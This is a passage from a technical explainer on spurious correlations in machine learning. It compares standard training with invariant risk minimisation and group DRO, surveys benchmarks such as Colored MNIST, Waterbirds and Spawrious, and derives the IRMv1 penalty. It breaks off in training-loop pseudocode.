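# Spurious correlations, and whether invariant risk minimisation or group DRO beats standard training

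## What is a spurious correlation, and why does standard training learn it?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails to hold elsewhere. In the usual thought experiment, an image classifier is trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pasture, and camels, mostly in desert. It does well on these photographs but misclassifies easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to tell green landscapes from beige ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used this example to motivate invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method meant to prevent the failure. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the other well-known method with this aim. Later comparisons have not always found either method better than standard training.

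In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were all about water, shore and the absence of people. In a third picture, also by the sea, it labelled the animal only as a "mammal".

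The main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that wildlife biologists leave in the field. The researchers trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of the animals in images taken on other days at those locations, and 41.04% at nine new locations. The mix of species was similar at the original and new locations, so that probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rate to 8.14% at the original locations and 19.56% at the new ones. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the scenery around the animal cannot explain the whole gap.

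### Risk, environments and groups

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, ERM picks the model f with the lowest average loss:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A model in use should have low risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the expected loss on a new example. ERM uses the average loss over the training set as an estimate of the risk. This is the right approach if training and test examples come independently from the same distribution and the training set is large enough for the flexibility of the model. Under that assumption, it is also right to use the background, because if cows stand on grass as often in the test data as in the training data, a classifier that ignores grass loses useful information.

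Problems arise when the assumption fails. Real data tend to come from several environments, meaning parts of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country, hospital or camera. Each environment e has its own risk, Rᵉ(f). Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one environment where 80% of the cows stand on grass and another where 90% do. If the camels follow the same proportions with sand, a classifier that uses only the background is right 80% of the time in the first environment, 90% in the second, and 85% on an equal pool of the two. On a coast where only 10% of the animals stand on their usual background, the same classifier is right 10% of the time.

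A randomly chosen validation set doesn't reveal this, since it has the same 85% mix as the training set. Pooling the data erases the warning sign, which was the difference between 80% and 90%. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, for the same reason. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

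The animal's shape is called a core feature because its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Crossing the two labels with the two backgrounds gives four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, has the same four-way structure. The background-only classifier gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong. Its average accuracy on the pool is 85%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. Each of the two imagined countries is an environment rather than a group, since it contains all four groups in its own proportions.

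Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain that research communities working on the same problem rarely cite one another and call it by different names: shortcut learning, simplicity bias or the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.

### When the spurious feature predicts the label better

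A network may learn the shortcut for either of two reasons. The simpler one is that the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature predicts the training labels better.

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, reduces this case to two binary inputs. The core input agrees with the label with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every environment. The shortcut agrees with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ varies between environments. Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights switches to following the shortcut alone once the average ρ in training exceeds γ. Compared with a rule that follows the core input, this adds (γ − ρ_test)/2 to the error, where ρ_test is the value of ρ in the test environment, so the switch does harm only if ρ_test is below γ.

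Relying on a spurious feature can help or hurt accuracy, depending on where the model is used. In Li's simulation γ is 0.55 and the training ρ is 0.80, so the core input is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. ERM relies on the shortcut. In a test environment with ρ = −0.30, the shortcut is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. With ρ = 0.70 it is right 85% of the time and still beats the core input.

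Medical imaging has a well-documented case of a model relying on a correlation that didn't hold elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network. Much of the 0.931 could be achieved without looking at the X-rays, since ranking patients by hospital alone gives 0.861.

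A follow-up experiment makes the cause fairly clear. The team drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

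The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it scored on data from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that dataset held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant in both unbalanced rows and absent in the balanced one.

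A network can easily learn to tell which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heatmaps showed that this hospital classifier had picked up, among much else, the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The heatmaps don't show what the pneumonia model used, but some later accounts treat them as if they did. Delzer and Bender, for instance, write that the pneumonia model relied on hospital-specific markers rather than on the lungs. That model still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. It probably used both the lungs and the source of the image.

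Some models built since 2018 have the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays without findings, then tested current diagnostic models on the edited images, including foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many tasks). In every model, adding one disease shifted the predictions for all the others. Some of that shift may be correct, because the generator also tended to enlarge the heart unprompted, in 35% to 50% of the images for most conditions, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

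### When the spurious feature is only easier to learn

In Li's model, if the core input is perfect, the same penalised regression gives the shortcut some weight but always less than the core input, and it never misclassifies anything. In neural networks, a good core feature often doesn't prevent reliance on a shortcut, because networks trained by gradient descent tend towards simple solutions. This tendency, known as simplicity bias, is the other reason they learn shortcuts.

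Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset to isolate the effect. Each image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. In one class the digit is a zero and the photograph shows a car; in the other the digit is a one and the photograph shows a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, but the digit is far simpler. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then shuffled one half at a time among the test images so that it no longer indicated the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy. The networks could have learned to use the photographs, since a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

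In that dataset, ERM gains little by favouring either half, so a network can ignore the photographs without losing accuracy on the training distribution. For a companion experiment, the team made synthetic data in which relying on the simple feature did reduce accuracy, because it was right 95% of the time while several complex features were right 100% of the time. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. Small fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95% test accuracy, even after a search over training settings. When the simple feature was deleted, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. With the simple feature present, their training accuracy had been 98% or higher, which suggests that they memorised the exceptions. A low training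 loss therefore does not show which feature a network is using. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in texture images, where networks relied on a few coarse cues although the many fine-grained ones predicted better.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, in a simple setting, that training can learn a shortcut instead of the feature that determines the label. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ (the XOR function), which no straight boundary can capture. A third input agrees with the label on most examples, the majority group, and disagrees on the rest, the minority group. Early in training, the weight on the third input grows exponentially. The network soon classifies the majority with a wide margin, so those examples contribute little further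 gradient and the network fails to learn the XOR feature. As the number of inputs grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0, even with enough data to learn XOR had the shortcut been absent. The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which the minority share shrinks towards zero. For a fixed minority share, preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that the network eventually learns XOR but also retains the shortcut.

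Recent work also makes the bias look less like a fixed property of networks, because it depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the digit-and-photograph test with digits that matched the label only 95% of the time and photographs that always did. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.81%. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, gave 14.17%, so the network still got most of the worst group wrong. Adam also did better than SGD on several standard benchmarks.

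The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A model costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for every label it predicts imperfectly, so its total cost on N examples is L + N·D. A simple shortcut has a small L and a larger D. It is the cheaper choice until N reaches

N* = (L_core − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_core)

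and beyond that point the core feature wins. They tested this on a variant of Colored MNIST, a benchmark of tinted digits, with colour right 75% of the time and digit shape always right. Small networks used colour when data were scarce and switched to shape when data were plentiful. Across many such set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The formula may also explain why Shah's networks never switched, since a shortcut that is right 95% of the time leaves a small denominator and hence a very large N*.

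More data does not always reduce reliance on spurious features, however. In another set-up, Marty and colleagues capped the digit's accuracy at 85% and added a complicated watermark that revealed which environment an image came from, and therefore how to interpret its colour. The networks relied on the digit at moderate sample sizes but switched to the watermark as the data grew. Simplicity bias had previously kept them from using the watermark. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise treats the value of simplicity bias as varying between kinds of image task.

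IRM looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across the training environments. Group DRO, as Delzer and Bender describe it, instead takes training examples with group labels and minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, using whichever features achieve that.

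## How do the benchmarks test for reliance on a spurious feature?

Some benchmarks divide data into environments, much as invariant risk minimisation does, and others divide it into groups, much as group DRO does. In Colored MNIST, a spurious feature predicts the label in two training environments, and the correlation reverses in a third environment used only for testing. In Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, each group is a combination of label and spurious feature, and every group occurs in both the training and the test data. Some groups are rare in training, and researchers score a model by its worst-group accuracy.

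### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test IRM. They took the grey MNIST images and made each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

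Because of the second step, even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time in all three environments. Colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, 85% on an equal pool of them, and 10% in the test environment, the same rates as the background in the cows and camels example. The colour swaps are independent of the label flips, so multiplying the probabilities gives how often each cue is right.

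| Which cue gives the right label | Pooled training data | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Digit only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Which cue a classifier uses matters only when the digit and the colour predict different labels. In those cases, the odds that colour is right are 17 to 9 in the pooled training data, and 4 to 3 even in the first training environment, where colour is less reliable. The most accurate classifier on the training distribution therefore always follows colour, and more data of the same kind would not change this. In the test environment, the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of the digit.

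Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. The training score is higher than any rule could achieve on fresh data from the same environments, so the network probably memorised some of the flipped labels. The test score is a little above 10%, which suggests that the network made some use of the digits. A network they trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test, close to the ceiling of 75%. IRM scored 66.9% on the coloured images.

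A model that ignores colour cannot reliably beat 75% in the test environment. A model that reversed the training link between colour and label would score 90%, but nothing in the training data favours that rule. A test score well above 75% is therefore a sign that somebody used test data in training or model selection.

Colored MNIST is an easy case in one respect, because the mix of digits and the mix of labels are the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that methods that match the distribution of features within each label could therefore, in principle, do as well on it as IRM. So success on Colored MNIST doesn't show that the task needed IRM's particular kind of invariance.

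### Four benchmarks with unequal groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds to test group DRO on large neural networks. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

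They also adapted two existing datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is whether the dataset lists the person as male or female. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the label is whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is whether the second contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These words are more common in contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences.

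CivilComments, the fourth standard benchmark, contains comments from online forums. The label is whether a comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether it mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of every training group.

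| Benchmark | Label | Training examples by attribute | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | | **On land** | **On water** |
| | Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| | Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |
| CelebA | | **Female** | **Male** |
| | Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| | Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | | **No negation** | **Negation** |
| | Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| | Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| | Neither | 66,630 | 1,992 |
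| CivilComments | | **No identity** | **Identity** |
| | Not toxic | 148,186 | 90,337 |
| | Toxic | 12,731 | 17,784 |

Landbirds are the larger class in Waterbirds, but some papers swap the counts for landbirds and waterbirds, including *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022).

The two rare groups in Waterbirds make up only 240 of the 4,795 training images. The average accuracy usually reported for Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the training data, so failures on these two groups barely lower it, even on the test images. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA the corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

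A benchmark measures accuracy on the worst group more reliably when the test set has more examples of that group. Sagawa and colleagues could make as many Waterbirds images as they liked, so they split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They warn that an ordinary validation set would be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group noisier. For MultiNLI, they re-split the data to leave more rare examples for validation and testing.

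CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men. If a model's true accuracy on blond men is 85%, chance alone can move its score by about five percentage points either way. Small differences between methods on CelebA therefore mean little unless they recur on other datasets.

### What each design can show

Good test accuracy on Colored MNIST shows that a method can extrapolate. Colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in the training environments, and the method has to infer from this small difference that colour may fail altogether. The result does not show that the method would help under a milder change, since colour would still predict the label better than the digit if it agreed with the label 80% of the time in the test environment. The reversal is a worst case, and whether it makes sense to prepare for it depends on the application. The design also makes model selection difficult,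 because a classifier that follows colour scores higher on validation data from the training environments.

Worst-group accuracy shows how low accuracy could fall if the proportions of known groups changed. A model that is right on at least 80% of every group is right on at least 80% of any mixture of them. The score does not measure accuracy on combinations absent from the data, such as a waterbird in a desert. It also requires somebody to have labelled the attribute, so a high score does not rule out reliance on some other spurious feature.

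The rare groups also provide counterexamples during training, so one simple remedy is to balance the groups. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images leaves 224 images in which the background carries no information about the bird. Idrissi and colleagues tested this kind of balancing, and any specialised method should have to beat it.

Colored MNIST also contains all four combinations of label and colour in its training data, so anyone with colour labels could balance the combinations in the same way. The benchmark is hard because the method receives environment labels rather than colour labels, and because the test data mixes the combinations in proportions far outside the training range.

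*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the worst-group problem from domain generalisation, where a model might be trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. A method can do well at one and badly at the other, so a result from one kind of benchmark is weak evidence about performance on the other.

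### Flaws in the older benchmarks

The result on Colored MNIST depends on the artificial label flips. Without them, a classifier using only the digit would be right 100% of the time, while one using only colour would still be right 85% of the time, so the best classifier on the training data would use the digit.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this case in a dialogue between two fictional students at the end of their paper. One student says that if some predictor makes no errors in any environment, aiming for zero training error makes sense even for someone who cares about invariance, although it may take data from many environments. The students suspect that much image classification is close to this case, because people label images by looking at them and several annotators often check one another. Predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray is different, since the label does not come from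 the image.

Colored MNIST is therefore a better model of the biopsy task than of ordinary object recognition. But clean labels do not remove the problem entirely, since Marty and colleagues still found it in small networks when data were scarce.

Another problem, which Idrissi and colleagues point out, is that three of the four worst-group benchmarks have a large class imbalance as well as a group imbalance, and the two are strongly correlated. A low score on blond men could mean that the model associates blond hair with women, or only that it rarely predicts "blond" for anyone.

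We can use the group counts to roughly separate the two effects. The odds against being blond are 48 to 1 among men in CelebA's training set and 5.7 to 1 in the dataset as a whole, so they are 8.4 times as high for men. The same calculation for the smallest group in each benchmark gives the following.

| Benchmark | Smallest group | Odds against its label, given the attribute | Odds in the whole dataset | Multiplier from the attribute |
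|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 62.5 | 3.3 | 18.9 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 48.2 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with negation | 8.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, no identity | 11.6 | 7.8 | 1.5 |

MultiNLI's overall odds are 2 to 1 only because its three classes are equal in size. In CivilComments, the odds against the smallest group come mostly from how rare toxic comments are, and the spurious attribute adds little. Waterbirds has by far the strongest spurious correlation of the four, and it is the only one where the attribute alone predicts the label well, with 95% accuracy against 76.8% for always answering "landbird". In CelebA, the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for both men and women.

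Experiments by Idrissi and colleagues roughly fit this picture. When they reweighted the classes to count equally, without using the attribute, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 61.3% to 67.5%. On Waterbirds it went from 85.5% to 86.1%, a difference within the error bars. Hill and colleagues note that some papers merge the CivilComments identities into a single attribute and others keep them separate, so the "worst group" is not the same in every paper, which complicates comparisons.

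Waterbirds also contains mistakes. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports landbirds labelled "waterbird", apparently because some species have similar names. It also reports backgrounds that already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could show a waterbird too. A mislabelled landbird on a land background is counted in the smallest group, waterbirds on land, where a model that recognises the bird correctly is marked wrong.

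After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues fixed the labels and removed the images with extra birds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. They compare this with the 60% Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original images. The corrections probably explain only part of the rise, because Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with ERM on the original version after a wider search over training settings. Hill and colleagues mention the errors but use the uncorrected labels.

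### Harder successors

Later benchmarks also use a spurious feature that researchers control, but make it harder to remove. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They discarded pictures whose automatic captions did not mention the right things, such as a dog. Every breed has the same number of images, so class balancing has no effect.

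Spawrious has two kinds of task, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own background. In the hard version, labradors appear on snow in 97% of their images in one training environment and 87% in the other, with the rest on beaches. Dachshunds appear mostly on mountains, in the same proportions. In the test data, every dachshund is on snow and every bulldog is on a mountain. The training data contain neither pairing, so reweighting the training examples cannot supply them.

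In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share another two, and the test swaps the backgrounds between the pairs. A network can use the background to narrow the choice to two breeds and then look at the dog to decide between them. This strategy is always right in training but would score zero in the test. A standard ERM network scored 98% to 99% on the training distribution and 58.7% in the hard many-to-many test, so it must have relied on the dog to a fair extent. None of the six methods that Lynch and colleagues tried with this network reached 70%.

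Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by checking how well ERM did on different splits. The hard versions are therefore hard partly because they were selected for ERM's poor performance, which may exaggerate its disadvantage against the other methods.

UrbanCars has two spurious features. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted the cars onto urban or country backgrounds and added a second object beside each car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25%, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 4,000 training images per class, so only about 20 images have neither feature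 matching the car.

With two spurious cues, worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to a model's reliance on each one, because both cues normally mislead in the worst group. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how far accuracy falls when only the background misleads, only the object does, or both do. ERM's accuracy was 97.6% on the training mix, 82.3% when only the background misled, 86.4% when only the object did, and 28.4% when both did.

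In one setting, Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong, raised worst-group accuracy to 58.3%. It reduced the accuracy drop due to the background from 15.3 to 8.1 points, but the drop due to the object grew from 11.2 to 13.3 points, which worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown.

The UrbanCars images are artificial, and *MiMu* (2025) notes that their shortcuts always have the same size and position. But the artificial construction also lets *Inference Dynamics* (2026) isolate the effect of one cue by replacing an image's background while leaving the car and the other object unchanged.

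Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun to have more classes and groups than Waterbirds and CelebA, which each have two classes and four groups. Both new datasets have four classes, with 8 groups in SpuCoAnimals and 16 in SpuCoSun. SpuCoSun also comes in two versions that differ in how quickly a network learns the spurious feature. Networks learn a feature with little variation, such as a ball that is always white, earlier in training than one with more variation, such as a ball that can be any colour. In both versions, the network still learns the spurious feature before the core one.

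ERM's average accuracy was about 96% on both versions of SpuCoSun. Its worst-group accuracy was 21.9% when the spurious feature was learned quickly and 29.3% when it was learned more slowly. But the version with the slower feature is harder for some methods that have to guess the groups, because these methods look for examples that a network gets wrong early in training.

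## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

IRM uses the differences between training environments to select which features to rely on. It searches for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. In the cows and camels example, the animal's shape passes this test, but the background fails because grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other.

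### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, wanted to find out which of many measured variables directly cause a target Y. They started from the fact that the relation between Y and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables, as long as the disturbance doesn't act on Y itself. Their method has three steps:

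1. For every subset of the variables, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the result contains only true causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the true set of causes passes its own test with at least that probability, and when it passes, the overlap of all the passing subsets can't contain anything outside it. The method is conservative. With only one environment, the empty subset also passes, so the method makes no causal claims.

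Twenty variables have more than a million subsets, so the search soon becomes too slow as the number of variables grows. The method also assumes that the inputs are meaningful quantities, some of which cause Y, and individual pixels don't fit that description. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the test for invariance but replaced the search over subsets with a learned representation.

### The principle as an optimisation problem

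They split the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. (They use the word "classifier" for regression too.) Φ elicits an invariant predictor if some w is optimal on top of Φ in all environments at once. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, this means that the average label among inputs with the same features must not depend on the environment:

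E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for any two environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both.

Invariance alone is not enough. A representation that throws everything away can be invariant, but it predicts badly. IRM therefore asks for the most accurate of the invariant predictors:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to w ∈ argmin Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ), taken over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

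Here w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment separately. For a neural network, that would mean solving a new training problem at every step.

### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with three variables:

- X₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ².
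- Y is X₁ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1.

So X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these weights:

| Y regressed on | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| Both: weight on X₁ | 1/11 | 1/21 |
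| Both: weight on X₂ | 10/11 | 20/21 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. The other weights differ by just a few hundredths, and IRM can detect that X₂ is unreliable only from this difference.

ERM on an equal pool of the two environments puts a weight of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. Its mean squared error on the training data is 0.92 where σ² = 10 and 0.96 where σ² = 20, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant rule, which predicts Y = X₁. The invariant rule is therefore much less accurate here unless the test environment differs from the training ones in a way that makes X₂ a much less reliable predictor of Y.

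Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to differ widely, through any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂ and any change to the noise in Y within a finite range. One of their examples fixes X₂ at a million, which would put the ERM prediction off by more than 900,000. A milder change can also favour the invariant rule. If the noise in Y has a variance of 0.1 and nothing else changes, the invariant rule has an error of 0.1 and ERM has an error of 0.88. But as long as X₂ keeps its equation and the variance of the noise in Y stays above about 0.88, ERM is the better predictor.

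Several older approaches don't find the invariant rule in this example. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, training for the worst environment (an idea close to group DRO) gives the same solution as training on some weighted average of the environments' losses. Here, training on any such average puts a weight between 10/11 and 20/21 on X₂. Methods that look for features with the same distribution everywhere reject X₁ because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction also rejects X₁, because the regression errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

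### From the principle to IRMv1

IRMv1 replaces the two-level problem with a single loss that gradient descent can minimise. The first step in deriving it is to turn the constraint into a penalty that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

The squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment is a poor penalty, because it can grow as the representation gets closer to the solution. In the example, suppose the features are X₁ and c·X₂, and w uses only the first, with weight 1. The penalty should shrink as c goes to 0, because the representation then contains less of X₂, but least squares compensates for a small c with a large weight. Where σ² = 10, the penalty rises from 1.65 at c = 1 to 83 at c = 0.1 and drops to 0 only at exactly c = 0, so gradient descent would move away from the solution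 at c = 0.

Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how badly w violates the normal equations, the conditions that define a least-squares solution. In the same example this penalty is c²σ⁴, which is 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other. It falls smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

There is still a loophole. Multiplying the features by a small number and dividing w by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty as small as one likes. To close it, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w and train only Φ. They prove that, for linear predictors, the fixed classifier can simply be the number 1. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy that multiplies it by 1. For squared error, the violation of the normal equations is now half the derivative of the loss with respect to w. Other losses have such a derivative too, which gives the general form:

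minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

The gradient shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. Since the loss is convex in w, a gradient of zero means that 1 is already the best scale. As *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) explains, this condition can replace the inner optimisation, and many later methods build on the same penalty.

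### The penalty in the example

With squared error, the gradient is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]). If Φ uses only the cause (Φ = X₁), both expectations equal σ², so the penalty is zero in both environments.

For the effect multiplied by some number a, Φ = aX₂, the gradient is 2a(21a − 20) where σ² = 10 and 2a(41a − 40) where σ² = 20. Both gradients are zero at a = 0, but then the model ignores the input. No other value of a makes both penalties zero, because the first gradient is zero only at a = 20/21, where the penalties are 0 and 3.29, and the second only at a = 40/41, where they are 0.91 and 0.

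Mixing the two variables also incurs a penalty. Call their weights v₁ and v₂. In each environment, the weights that give zero penalty form an ellipse, and the two ellipses meet at only two points. One is v₁ = v₂ = 0, which always predicts zero, and the other is v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0, the invariant rule. Training chooses the invariant rule because the ordinary loss is lower for it, with errors of 10 and 20 compared with 20 and 40 for always predicting zero.

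This exact result needs an infinitely large λ. For a finite λ, minimising the IRMv1 loss over all pairs of weights gives a compromise:

| λ | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The weight on the effect falls slowly because the penalty grows roughly with the fourth power of that weight, so it is tiny once the weight is small. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) classifies methods of this kind by the leading term of their penalty. It shows that penalties with a quadratic leading term can remove a shortcut completely at a finite strength, while those with a fourth-power leading term only shrink it. The paper puts IRM in the fourth-power class, but with higher-order terms that can make the response to a stronger penalty irregular. In its experiments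 with simple networks, reliance on the shortcut did not fall steadily as λ increased. A larger λ is therefore not always safer, even apart from its impact on the useful features.

### The training loop

Each training step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data. Squaring one noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average, because the noise gets squared too. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the gradients from two separate batches, whose noise is independent.

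```
set w = 1 and never update it
repeat until training ends:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two separate batches A and B from e
        loss_A = average loss of w · Φ(x) on A
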